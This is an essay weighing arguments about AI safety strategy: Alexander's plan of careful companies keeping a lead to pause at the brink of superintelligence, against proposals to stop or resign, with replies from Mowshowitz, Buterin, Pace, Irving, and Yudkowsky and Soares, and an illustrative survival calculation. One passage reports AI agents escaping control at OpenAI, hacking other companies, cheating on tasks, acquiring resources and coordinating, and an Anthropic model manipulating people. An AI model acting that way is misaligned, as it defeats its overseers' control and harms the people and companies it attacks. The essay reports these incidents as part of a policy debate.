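Buterin summarizes the plan in four steps: the careful companies race to widen their lead as much as they can, pause, turn to safety, and then release. The first step is already happening. Alexander describes it more gently, writing that the plan benefits if the careful companies are as far ahead as possible. A lead can also grow because a company guards its secrets better or because a government restricts its rivals' supply of chips, so the plan doesn't strictly require maximum speed. But a company has to keep advancing to reach the brink first, and a supporter of the plan has to accept years of racing to get a pause of a few months at the end.

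### What a stop would give away

Suppose a careful company is on course to reach the brink of superintelligence in January 2029, and its nearest rival, which is careless, will get there in July. Under the fallback, the careful company halts in January, works on alignment for six months and releases its system around the end of June. If it instead stops for good today, the rival still reaches the brink in July and has no reason to wait. The world gets superintelligence around the middle of 2029 either way, but only under the fallback will its builders have spent half a year trying to make it safe.

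The example makes Alexander's argument look very strong, but it assumes that the careful company's decision to stop doesn't change the rival's schedule. The rival might move more slowly without the leader's published ideas to copy, or faster because it gains the leader's customers and staff. Most of the later dispute about stopping is about which effect is larger and whether a halt would also change governments' minds.

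The loss is smaller when there is more than one careful company. If two careful companies were due to reach the brink in January 2029 and a careless rival in March, one could drop out today and the other would still have its two-month lead. The remaining company would not have the first one's researchers, but it also would not have to negotiate with anyone. So even on Alexander's premises, one careful company might do little harm by stopping, though the fallback would be gone if they all stopped. His argument is strongest against a rule that every careful company is supposed to follow.

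Alexander says the fallback needs a long lead, companies that take alignment seriously and will use up the lead on a pause when the time comes, and alignment teams good enough to make the pause worthwhile. The first plank removes the lead, and the second would remove the alignment team, along with many of the people who would insist on a pause at the brink if an executive were tempted to skip it.

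Each plank is also addressed only to people who are already worried, and only they are likely to obey it. If a tenth of a company's staff fear what they are building and all leave, the company keeps the other nine tenths and becomes slightly slower and much less careful. In the same way, a moral call to stop will have the most effect on the most conscientious company, leaving the field to those that ignored it.

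An American ban might gain more time than any single company could by stopping, because it would also bind the careless American companies, and the next in line would be Chinese. But if the Chinese developers carried on until they caught up, America would have lost its entire lead without using the time to experiment on AIs at the brink. A temporary ban that allowed alignment research to continue would be closer to the fallback than to SURA.

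Decker gives an economist's version of the same argument. He thinks AI companies can reduce the risk by taking costly precautions, such as monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous. A company can do this only if it has some market power and a lead over its competitors. If the leaders paused now, the followers would catch up and everybody would have to take more risks. Decker would use the lead gradually as problems arise, whereas Alexander would save most of it for the end. They agree that a permanent halt today would waste it, though partly for opposite reasons. Decker thinks the danger is still years away, and he predicts that people who paused over the models of late 2026 would later feel silly. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 has to argue that a halt would be too early even this close to it.

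### Why the gain might be small

An early stop could still be a good trade if it made a global pause much more likely. Alexander says a pause becomes more likely when the public understands the danger, politicians have learned about it, and the technology to verify a treaty exists. A company's halt may help with the first two, since it would be front-page news, but it wouldn't by itself let American inspectors count chips in China. And if the main obstacle to a deal is that each government suspects the other of cheating, one company's halt won't make either government more trusting.

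In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander goes further and holds that SURA lowers even the chance of a pause. It could do this by removing influential people from AI companies. *Pacing the Frontier* is hard to dismiss as the work of outsiders because its signatories include people who run research at the leading companies. If they had all resigned a year earlier, they could have signed an open letter as former employees, but some of their successors might have lobbied against it. A country that has already banned its own AI companies may also have less to offer a rival in exchange for a similar ban.

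Decker thinks companies will treat warnings as a ploy if they come from people who would oppose AI under any circumstances, and will listen only if they can see a path to future profits. He also thinks that saying no decent person would work for an AI company throws away the chance to persuade the people inside. That seems right about some executives. But a pause would need support from employees and governments, not all of whom are moved by profits, and a person who gives up a well-paid job is at least hard to accuse of exaggerating the danger for money.

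Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a pause is the best outcome, that it probably won't happen, and that a large part of humanity's chances of success depends on the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that SURA would wreck the fallback if everyone carried it out in full. But nobody is about to do that, and he thinks the effect of a few more companies or employees stopping is much less obvious. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even the fallback. He also argues that the world should prepare for both outcomes, but that each person doesn't have to. One group can campaign for a ban while another works on alignment.

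That division of labor weakens Alexander's complaint against people who work only on a pause. It is a weaker defense of those who call the other group's work immoral, because their campaign succeeds to the extent that it shrinks that group.

### Four assumptions

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims. One is that alignment is almost certain to fail, at least under the conditions of the fallback. Another is that racing to superintelligence under these conditions is "deontologically evil", meaning wrong even if the consequences are good. The others are that racing uses up valuable time and that people who quit help raise awareness and bring about a pause. Mowshowitz calls these key arguments for SURA but says the list isn't complete, so SURA could be a good idea even if all four were false.

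Alexander argues that the fallback is dangerous but not hopeless. If alignment were sure to fail in a race, the fallback would not be worth protecting. A plan that uses AIs for alignment research depends on their staying useful up to the brink, even if they are slightly misaligned. Mowshowitz respects the people who think the fallback is doomed and says they have good arguments, but they haven't fully convinced him. He thinks alignment might turn out to be difficult but quite doable, or that building superintelligence might end in disaster even after somebody had solved alignment.

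Forecasts can't settle the moral claim, because a person who believes it is always wrong to help build something that may kill everyone won't change their mind on hearing that somebody worse would build it otherwise. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist but finds the description apt. Alexander's clearest answer came a month later, in the reply to Buterin that Pace quotes. Alexander's first choice is for everyone, governments included, to agree on a mutual pause. His second is a pause worked out among the companies that take alignment most seriously. If both fail, he says, it doesn't follow that people should press the better side to surrender, which he compares to asking one country to disarm while its enemies keep their weapons. He admits that the careful companies might not reach an agreement, so he thinks a company has a duty to try for one but no duty to lose if the attempt fails.

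The claim that racing burns time is the most awkward for Alexander, because his fallback is also supposed to provide time. If years of racing by the careful companies bring the brink forward for everyone, they may lose more time than the few months the fallback saves for the end. In the timetable above, the careless rival reaches superintelligence in July 2029. If it would have needed until July 2030 without the leader's ideas to copy, a stop today would have delayed superintelligence by a year, twice as long as the pause at the brink. Alexander could reply that months at the brink, with the best AIs helping, are worth more than months now, and that if racing speeds rivals up only a little, a careful company loses more by stopping than the world gains. Both parts of this reply depend on quantities that people can only estimate roughly, though Mowshowitz says flatly that advancing capabilities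 burns time.

Alexander's position is hardest to defend on the fourth claim if that claim means only that resignations attract attention. In September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies were gambling with people's lives. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces a copy of his post that shows 172 million views within about a week. Alexander has to argue that such attention doesn't bring a pause much closer, or that a steady loss of worried employees does more harm than the publicity does good. Both could be true of the hundredth resignation even if the first did much more good than harm, because newspapers give repeated events less coverage and alignment teams run out of people.

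### How much a stop would have to gain

A short calculation makes the trade clearer. Neither Alexander nor his critics made it, and the numbers are only illustrations. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and *c* the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Now suppose that SURA raises the chance of a pause by Δ*p* and lowers the chance of surviving without one by Δ*c*. The overall chance becomes

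(*p* + Δ*p*)*a* + (1 − *p* − Δ*p*)(*c* − Δ*c*).

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that SURA improves the odds only if

Δ*p*(*a* − *c* + Δ*c*) > (1 − *p*)Δ*c*.

The left side is the benefit in worlds where SURA causes a pause that would not otherwise happen. The right side is the damage to the fallback, weighted by how likely the world was to need it in the first place.

Suppose *p* is 0.10, which is within the range that *AI 2040* gives for its own deal, and *a* is 0.85, which matches Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 percent risk of catastrophe even with the deal. Suppose also that the fallback has a 40 percent chance of working and that SURA would reduce that to 30 percent. The condition becomes 0.55 × Δ*p* > 0.09, so SURA has to raise the chance of a pause by about 16 points, from 10 percent to 26. That is a large increase to expect from some resignations and a halt at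 one company.

A pessimist might put the fallback's chances at 5 percent and expect SURA to reduce them to 1 percent. The condition is then 0.84 × Δ*p* > 0.036, so a Δ*p* of about 4 percentage points is enough. SURA is much easier to justify in this case, even though it eliminates four fifths of the fallback's chances, because those chances were already small.

All the rows in this table use the same *p* and *a*. Other combinations show that the dispute is about more than how hard alignment is.

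| View of the fallback | *c* | Δ*c* | Points SURA must add to the chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good, and a stop would ruin it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 42 |
| Fairly good, and a stop would cost a quarter of it | 0.40 | 0.10 | 16 |
| Fairly good, and a stop would hardly hurt it | 0.40 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Nearly hopeless, and a stop would ruin most of the rest | 0.05 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Fairly good, and a stop would slightly help it | 0.40 | −0.02 | None |

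An optimist about alignment who thinks a stop would do little damage still needs it to raise the chance of a pause by 4 points, the same as the pessimist. In the last row, which is close to what Mowshowitz expects of reasonable versions of SURA, a stop would be worthwhile even if it slightly reduced the chance of a pause. If Alexander is right that SURA makes a pause less likely, it fails in every row where it also harms the fallback, including the pessimist's. People can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about SURA, because they expect different things to happen after a company stops or an employee resigns.

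For a single engineer, both changes are tiny, so the decision depends on their ratio. The condition is approximately Δ*p*/Δ*c* > (1 − *p*)/(*a* − *c*). The optimist's 40 percent makes the right side 2, so each point lost from the fallback must add more than two points to the chance of a pause. For the pessimist, the figure is about 1.1. Pessimism about alignment thus lowers the required ratio by less than half. The pessimist needs a much smaller gain in the larger example mainly because a fallback worth 5 percent can't lose 10 points.

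The numbers also support the point Mowshowitz conceded. With a 40 percent fallback, the overall chance of survival is 44.5 percent, and about four fifths of that comes from worlds without a pause. The fallback supplies more than half of the total whenever *c* is above roughly 9 percent. So a person can think a race would probably kill everyone and still place most of their hope in surviving one. Only someone nearly certain of disaster would get most of their hope from a pause, unless they think a pause is much likelier than *AI 2040* does.

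The calculation counts only survival, so it overstates the value of the fallback. If the fallback works, one or two companies will control an aligned superintelligence. A company that successfully burned its lead might therefore prevent extinction but still bring about the irreversible concentration of power that the AI Futures Project also fears. Someone who thinks permanent rule by a handful of executives is half as good as the world after a treaty should count a 40 percent chance of it as 20 percent. If SURA puts a quarter of that at risk, the required gain falls from 16 points to about 6.

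The calculation also leaves out time. If a stop delays superintelligence by a year, that year may allow a treaty or an alignment discovery that nobody planned for. Supporters of SURA can count this as part of Δ*p* or as a smaller Δ*c*, but they have to estimate it, and so does Alexander when he calls the gain infinitesimal. Someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong whatever the odds doesn't need the estimate, and will ask why a company's good intentions entitle it to risk everyone else's lives.

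## The case for refusing to take part, whatever rivals do

Mowshowitz doesn't think good intentions are enough. He opens his reply to Alexander by saying that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should probably stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. Most people would accept this rule for any other product. He writes that anyone who keeps building needs a "damn good reason".

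### Who has to justify themselves

Under this rule, an engineer could keep her job if she showed that her work makes a catastrophe less likely, but she couldn't treat the job as neutral until critics proved that it does harm. Alexander in effect puts the burden on the other side, since he wants people who favor a stop to show that it would bring a global pause closer. The choice matters a great deal because the evidence is so thin. If nobody can tell whether fifty resignations would raise or lower the chance of extinction, under Mowshowitz's rule the fifty should leave, while on Alexander's approach they may as well stay.

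The usual reason for staying at an AI company is that a worse company would build the same thing anyway. For that to justify one person's work, her employer must actually be more careful than its rivals, not just have that reputation. It must also be willing to give up its lead when billions of dollars are at stake, and she must make some difference to how things go. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic isn't pursuing either of Alexander's plans as well as it could, and he rejects blaming incentives for one's own choices. The first objection weakens the argument for staying but doesn't defeat it, because a company can fall well short of ideal and still be better than its competitors. The second is more fundamental, because the race consists of decisions by people who each cite the race to justify them.

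Despite the title of his post, Mowshowitz shares Alexander's view that the fallback matters. They disagree about Alexander's claim that work on one plan harms the other. Mowshowitz says this is true in general but often false of the specific actions people complain about. Public awareness, better-informed politicians, verification technology and companies that take alignment seriously would each help both plans, though not equally. For example, equipment that lets American inspectors confirm that a Chinese data center is idle would also let two rival companies check on each other, which they would need to do during a mutual pause at the brink. An executive who has come to fear misaligned AI is more likely to use the company's lead to work on safety and less likely to lobby against a treaty.

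Stopping is a harder case. Mowshowitz and Alexander could both be right, because Mowshowitz is considering a few more departures and Alexander is considering the departure of everyone who is worried. Mowshowitz's rule works better than SURA here, because the reasons for staying can get stronger as people leave. If an alignment team shrinks from eighty people to four, the four should still leave under SURA, but under Mowshowitz's rule they may have a good enough reason to stay, since they can be fairly confident that nobody else will do their work.

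### Acts that are wrong whatever the odds

Some opponents of the fallback think racing is wrong whatever the results. Deontologists, who believe in prohibitions of this kind, often give the example of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon mustn't do it, although four more people would live. If building a machine that may kill everyone is wrong in the same way, it is still wrong when a careless rival would otherwise build it first, and the rival would be responsible for doing so.

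Philosophers have argued about a similar case for half a century. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who hears of a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic chemist who will advance the research faster. If only consequences matter, George should take the job and work slowly on purpose. Williams thought this reasoning was incomplete, because each person has a special responsibility for what he himself does, and other people's plans can't oblige him to give up his deepest commitments. Many alignment researchers at AI companies are in George's position, except that they hope to make a dangerous technology safe, while George could only delay the weapons.

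The stakes are also much higher than in George's case. Many philosophers who believe in such prohibitions think they give way when enough lives depend on it, so that a person may lie or even kill to prevent a large enough disaster. Because human extinction is the largest possible disaster, recklessly building the machine is about as wrong as an act can be, but preventing extinction is also the strongest possible justification for building it, provided that doing so really lowers the risk. Anyone who doesn't treat the prohibition as absolute therefore still has to consider how much safer the careful company is.

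A rule against killing is also hard to apply to the AI companies because they are taking a risk, not trying to kill anyone. The rule can't simply be extended to cover risk, since every driver puts strangers in some danger. People accept driving because the danger is small, nearly everyone benefits, and governments license drivers and ban the worst of them. Superintelligence does badly by these standards. Even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is far more risk than any regulator would let an airline impose on its passengers, who at least chose to fly.

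Someone on Alexander's side could answer the point about consent. Suppose a careless company's superintelligence would have a 60 percent chance of killing everyone and a careful company's would have a 40 percent chance. If one of them is going to build it, anyone who wants to live would choose the careful company, which could then claim to be doing what the public would want. But people would make that choice only if they had to accept one of the two, and many would rather have neither. The careful company is also the one estimating that its system is safer, and it has obvious reasons to believe that.

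### Buterin and the golden rule

Vitalik Buterin worries about this kind of self-serving judgment. He claims only medium confidence in his views, and his objection doesn't depend on a high chance of extinction. He starts from the principle that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He connects this principle with the Golden Rule and Immanuel Kant, and he absorbed it from Alexander's blog.

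His main text is Alexander's 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. In it, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. He called violence and emotional rhetoric symmetric weapons because they work equally well for both. People can win with symmetric weapons, but it is a coincidence if the winners are also right.

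Buterin says the fallback is not a beautiful weapon. Chips and trade secrets work as well for a reckless company as for a careful one, and a reckless company may even get ahead more easily because it doesn't spend time or money on precautions. Alexander could answer that the pause at the end of his plan is asymmetric, because only a company that fears misaligned AI would give up months of its lead to prevent it. That's true of the pause, but the company has to win the race first, and being careful doesn't help it win.

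Buterin also thinks people overestimate how often they are fighting villains. He quotes a Chinese podcast about the "block size war", a bitter dispute among Bitcoin users over how much data each block of the currency's ledger should hold. The podcast describes what happens when two equally great ideals collide, each with believers who have staked everything on it. Buterin suggests the average human conflict may be like this. If so, someone who shows the other side no mercy for the sake of justice does much the same damage as someone who is selfish.

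This helps to explain his sympathy for developers in China and elsewhere who publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Critics call them "distillation attackers", after the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and Buterin finds the insult hard to take seriously. He points out that if AI is "only" as important as the industrial revolution, it's natural to want everyone to share it, and to object when a small group in one country decides who will be a second-class citizen. A developer with that motive may be careless about alignment and still be acting on principle. But a misaligned superintelligence is equally dangerous whether or not its builders meant well, and that applies to the careful companies too.

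Whether the fallback fails Buterin's test depends on how one words the rule behind it. Suppose the rule is that anyone who thinks they are more careful than their rivals should race ahead of them. Most developers can persuade themselves that they are more careful, so if everyone followed the rule, nearly everyone would race. Something like this may already have happened. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions people who said they were so scared of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that they had to start AI companies and beat him to it. Yudkowsky and Soares, with low confidence, consider Hassabis the least bad of the leading executives. The stories are second-hand, but they show how worried people can disagree about whether the same man is the danger.

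Now suppose the rule is to offer everyone a mutual pause and keep going only if they refuse. If everyone followed that rule, they would all accept and the race would end. The rule therefore passes the test, and it is close to what Alexander says he wants. SURA passes too, since the race would also end if everyone stopped regardless of what others did. The test can't be used to choose between the two rules, because they lead to different results only when some people ignore them. In that case, SURA leaves AI development to the people who ignored it. If the worried companies offer a pause first instead, the race continues, and each company can claim that the others refused. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest against a company that widens its lead without having seriously offered to stop.

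### Is "accelerate" a fair summary?

Buterin's account of the fallback is harsher than Alexander's. At the start of his essay, Buterin describes a plan in which the good companies "accelerate as fast as they can" and turn to safety afterwards. In Alexander's definition, the leading companies mainly stop, and he doesn't tell anyone to accelerate. Buterin omits the mutual pause from his first summary but includes it in a second. In both summaries he makes the race the first step of the plan, whereas Alexander treats it as the situation the companies are stuck in.

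But Alexander does want those companies "as far in the lead as possible", and an engineer at one of them would reasonably take that as encouragement to work faster. Alexander doesn't use Buterin's word, but it is close to what the plan requires in practice.

Buterin is less fair when he compares Alexander's passage to a post by Suhail, an American tech entrepreneur, that he describes as openly domineering and jingoistic. He grants that Alexander's tone is much wiser, but says the two plans amount to basically the same thing. In both, he says, AI is dangerous and the authors are the good guys, so they should build it first. The plans would look alike while no treaty was available, but they would differ as soon as China offered one, because Alexander would want to sign it.

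Buterin blames the resemblance on a change in the Bay Area's AI circles, which he says have gone from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition". Roughly, a large coalition looks for terms that people who distrust one another could all accept, while a small coalition relies on a few trusted people getting ahead of everyone else. The fallback is clearly the second kind, since a handful of companies would decide when to release a superintelligence and whether it was safe enough, and everybody else would have to live with the result. Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, which would involve about the largest coalition possible, so the charge fits his fallback much better than his views as a whole. A small coalition may be all that anyone can build in the last months of a race, but people who expect to fall back on one may put less work into building a large one.

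### Arguments from the lesser evil

In his reply on X, Alexander said he was all in favor of asymmetric weapons (he wrote "symmetric", evidently by mistake) and bargains that benefit everyone. He used four comparisons, which Pace reproduces, to defend his refusal to ask the better side to give up.

Alexander thinks both major American parties lie constantly and have bad people among their leaders, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a campaign. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert Ukraine's army or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. He would like a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should scrap its own while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter (now X), but stays because bad people would dominate the public square if the honest ones left. He admits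 that none of these comparisons is perfect, but thinks any of them is better than asking repeatedly, and ever more emphatically, why people who oppose the doom machine are building it.

Pace replied with four comparisons of his own. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Another is set in a world where firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would fill the sky with smoke and starve everyone. Badistan is secretly building enough of them to blackmail its neighbor Goodistan. Thirdistan finds out and races to build its own, so that it can seize power from Goodistan first and then deal with Badistan. In a third, a social network called TwitBook is so addictive that its users are dying. Its competitor, FaceSpace, is just as deadly,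 but FaceSpace's owners plan to make it safe once everyone has joined. The last is the safety company that turns to building a doomsday device.

The comparisons differ mainly in whether the lesser evil is itself dangerous and whether the worse rival is still active.

| Comparison | Made by | Does the lesser evil add to the danger? | Is the worse rival still active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for Democrats | Alexander | No, somebody will hold office anyway | Yes |
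| Supplying Ukraine's army | Alexander | No, the invader caused the war | Yes |
| Keeping nuclear weapons | Alexander | Partly, since any arsenal could start a catastrophe | Yes |
| Staying on Twitter | Alexander | Slightly, since good users keep the site popular | Yes |
| The citizens' militia | Pace | Yes | No |
| Thirdistan's warheads | Pace | Yes | No |
| FaceSpace | Pace | Yes | Yes |
| The safety company's doomsday device | Pace | Yes | Yes |

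Alexander thinks that once a global pause has failed, somebody will build superintelligence and people can only influence who does. Voters in an American election are in a similar position, because they affect who becomes president but don't create the office or make it more powerful. If he is right, the comparison is a good one, except that a losing party can try again four years later. But the companies in an AI race also affect how soon it ends, and the winner's own system may kill everyone.

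Ukraine didn't start the war, and its army is no threat to the people it protects. The comparison would be closer if Ukraine's only effective weapon had a one in three chance of killing everybody on Earth, Ukrainians included. Some people might still say its engineers should keep working on it if Russia were about to finish something worse. But this would no longer be obvious, and few would accuse an engineer who resigned of desertion. "Surrender" is also the wrong word for a pause like the one Irving proposes, because the company starts training again if its rivals don't pause too.

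Nuclear disarmament is a closer match, since a large arsenal endangers its owner along with everyone else. But a country keeps nuclear weapons partly because the fear of retaliation deters its enemies. A careful company's half-finished superintelligence doesn't stop a careless company from finishing its own, and may well make the careless company hurry.

Twitter is the only one of Alexander's examples in which good people help keep the bad thing going, because a site with no honest users would be less worth visiting. He can accept this because one user adds very little to the harm and can leave at any time. A leading AI company adds much more to the harm, and although it can also stop at any time, it can't take back what its rivals have already learned from it.

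Each of Pace's lesser evils is itself dangerous, a feature that Alexander's comparisons mostly leave out. But in the stories about the militia and the warheads, someone has already foiled the worse rival, and Pace asks only whether to reward the other party or punish it too. A government that has beaten the cartels should obviously arrest the militia as well, but Alexander is worried about what the militia should do while the cartels are still marching on the capital. Both stories also include a government strong enough to defeat either side, and if governments stopped AI companies in the same way, nobody would need a fallback.

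The militia story is still a useful warning about what happens when the worse rival disappears. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building one, and almost none of his colleagues left with him. By then they had other reasons to stay, including the war with Japan and curiosity about whether the bomb would work. People who join an AI company only to beat a careless competitor may find their reasons change too.

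Pace's closest match for a company following Alexander's plan is FaceSpace, because TwitBook is still killing people and FaceSpace's owners want to build the lethal thing first and fix it later. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since FaceSpace lets the public in while it's still deadly, whereas the company would try to make its system safe before releasing it. But the company would have to release the system on its rival's schedule, even if it hadn't finished making it safe. Pace asks whether he should join FaceSpace or condemn it along with TwitBook. A person could also condemn both and refuse to work for either, while hoping that FaceSpace's engineers succeed.

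In the last comparison, the safety company's staff are "slightly smarter about safety", and the answer would be less clear if they were far smarter. Each man has picked examples in which his conclusion follows from the setup. Which examples fit depends on how much safer the careful company's superintelligence would be than a rival's. If it would be much less likely to kill people, working there is something like voting for the lesser evil, but if it would be almost as likely to kill them, the company is one more maker of doomsday devices.

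### If every race ends the same way

Yudkowsky and Soares think a careful company's superintelligence would be almost exactly as likely to kill people as a careless company's. Both contributed to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a long introduction to the danger published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president. *The Problem* predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. It argues that AI won't stop improving at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals of some kind, and that these would very likely be the wrong goals. On this view, the careful company isn't a lesser evil, and there is no point in protecting its lead.

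Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go to show how little time AI may spend near the human level. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten a human professional in a match to never losing one to the best. If AI research goes the same way, a company that meant to stop at the brink of superintelligence might pass it before anyone noticed. But a Go program can practice by playing millions of games against itself and scoring every one, which isn't possible in most research. General AI systems have also improved steadily enough for evaluators to chart their progress, and a company can stop a training run to test what it has.

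Many senior researchers are very worried without being this sure. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most cited scientists, who thought it would be reasonable to tell governments that AI had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within twenty years. Hinton has also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent. Mowshowitz's rule applies at either figure, because it covers anything that might kill everyone, but neither figure is high enough to make the fallback worthless.

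Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even, according to the profile *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). This estimate can sound milder than his argument because it combines the chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years with the chance that it kills everyone if they do. Someone who put the first at 60 percent and the second at 95 percent would arrive at 57 percent overall, but would still think that a race to superintelligence was almost sure to end in extinction and would see hardly any value in a careful company's lead.

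MIRI's claim covers only today's methods, and the careful companies would use their lead to look for better ones, so Alexander's argument could still hold. The claim defeats his argument only if a few months of that work wouldn't change the methods much, which is a question about research, not ethics.

Both sides can cite events from 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a grudging account at the end of that month, and in August outsiders learned that the situation had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Swarms of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They had also pressured one another and chosen leaders. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien also mention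 a similar incident in which an Anthropic model manipulated people.

A leading company lost control of its agents and was slow to explain what had happened, which weakens the case for the fallback. Anthropic's similar trouble weakens it too, because the fallback depends on a real difference between careful and careless companies, and Anthropic has a better reputation for caution. But these AIs were weak enough for people to catch, and researchers can learn from AIs that misbehave while they are still weak. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but possible can reasonably keep that view despite this record.

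Yudkowsky and Soares reject the fallback, but they don't expect much from a company that stops alone either. In the book's online supplement, they write that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its partner Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him. They add that if OpenAI did close, another company or country would destroy the world instead, which is also Alexander's premise about races. They think a plan that fails if Altman or the head of Google says no "is no plan at all". They want a globally coordinated halt, which governments would design with advice from people who know about chips, data centers and monitoring foreign powers, and without giving the AI companies a vote.

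Alexander's fallback is such a plan, because it works only if a few executives choose to pause when they are closest to winning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the leading executives, as of 2025, didn't seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. If they are right, even an optimist about alignment should doubt that the executives would pause. But an executive who wouldn't keep a promise to stop for six months is even less likely to close the company for good because someone tells him it is ethical. The same distrust is therefore a reason not to rely on SURA's first plank.

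An engineer at an AI company who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares has no reason to stay for the sake of the fallback, and she can't expect to prevent the catastrophe just by resigning. She might still resign because she hopes it will help convince a government, or because she doesn't want to help build the AI that causes the catastrophe.

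## The case for a conditional pause by one company

In his reply to Alexander, Geoffrey Irving proposes that one company pause training, watch what the others do, and resume if they don't join. His argument depends on the company being able to start again, unlike an engineer who quits in protest and can't easily get her job back if nobody follows her. Irving says Alexander admits, deep in his essay, that he is arguing against a weaker version of the proposal.

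A pause with a plan to resume isn't SURA as Alexander defines it, but he and Irving still disagree. Alexander wants careful companies to negotiate a joint pause, whereas Irving thinks one of them could reasonably stop before there is any agreement.

Alexander has made a similar complaint about his own opponents. His Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an invented dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China pause together, while the opponent keeps replying as though America would pause alone. Irving argues that pausing "alone" can also mean several different plans, and that an argument against stopping forever doesn't refute the case for stopping temporarily.

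### What the company would do

In Irving's scenario, a leading company, which he suggests calling OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped capability research. He allows for a narrow version that stops only frontier training runs, the enormous computations that produce a new top model. The broad version also stops small-scale capability research, such as cheap experiments that test a new training method before anyone spends heavily on it.

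If the small experiments continue during a pause, researchers keep finding improvements that the company can use as soon as it resumes. The company loses little of its lead, but it also barely delays dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic put off a training run for six weeks this autumn and let its research continue, the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this median is slightly too low, but even a delay several times as long would be small. A joint pause would need to be much closer to Irving's broad version to cause a substantial delay, and that version would hurt the company more if nobody joined.

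The company would define the pause itself, in terms of its own teams and projects, which Irving expects to be much easier and less disruptive than a joint definition. Companies that wanted to stop together would first have to agree on what they were giving up, and their lawyers could spend months on the difference between a training run and a product update. The pausing company would also say that it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and align it over time with what they are doing.

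Letting the company set its own terms makes a pause easier to start, but it also makes it harder to tell whether rivals have followed. Three rivals could all say they had paused if one stopped its largest training runs, another delayed a release, and the third moved its researchers to a "product" team where they do the same work. Most of the benefit comes from a joint pause, so the companies would still need a shared definition fairly soon.

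Irving would move staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, which avoids much of the damage Alexander expects from SURA. The alignment team would grow, product work would bring in money, and the people who know how to train a frontier model would still be there if the company had to resume. But experts in training large models would need more than a few weeks to become good alignment researchers, and much product work makes AI better at long, difficult tasks. A company that put most of its researchers on such work could technically be pausing while its systems became considerably more capable.

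The company resumes training if its pause doesn't cause others to pause, so it has to decide how long to wait. Two weeks may not be enough for a rival's board to meet and agree on a response, while a year would use up any lead an American company is likely to have. Announcing an end date would reassure staff and investors that the company wasn't giving up, but a reluctant rival would then know exactly how long it had to hold out.

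### Could everyone start again?

Some people doubt that training would resume so easily. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on better chips in the long run and on growing investment in the short run. Investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period of low funding and interest. To wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

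This objection is weak against a two-month trial by one company, because other companies would still be spending. The investors most likely to panic would be the paused company's own, and they would probably press it to resume early. The objection is stronger if the trial succeeds and the whole industry stops. Katja Grace thinks there is little risk that AI development would then stay stopped for an extremely long time. She is probably right about a pause of months, since the chips, data centers and published research would still exist. After a pause of many years, companies might have to rebuild teams and persuade new investors, though earlier AI winters did end.

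### Is it easier to promise a pause than to begin one?

Alexander treats a promise to pause if others do as easier to get than a unilateral pause. This seems right, because a company that would stop whatever its rivals did should also be willing to stop if they all stopped too, and many other companies would accept only the conditional version. Campaigners therefore seem to lose nothing by asking for the conditional promise.

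Irving says the game theory is more complicated than that. Executives know whether they have stopped their own training runs, but if they promise to stop when their rivals do, they must first judge whether the rivals have done enough, using "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence". Some of that evidence consists of guesses about a rival's intentions, which depend partly on what the rival thinks the executives intend. Irving says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A board may find it easier to cancel a project than to commit to canceling one later based on a disputed interpretation of a competitor's behavior.

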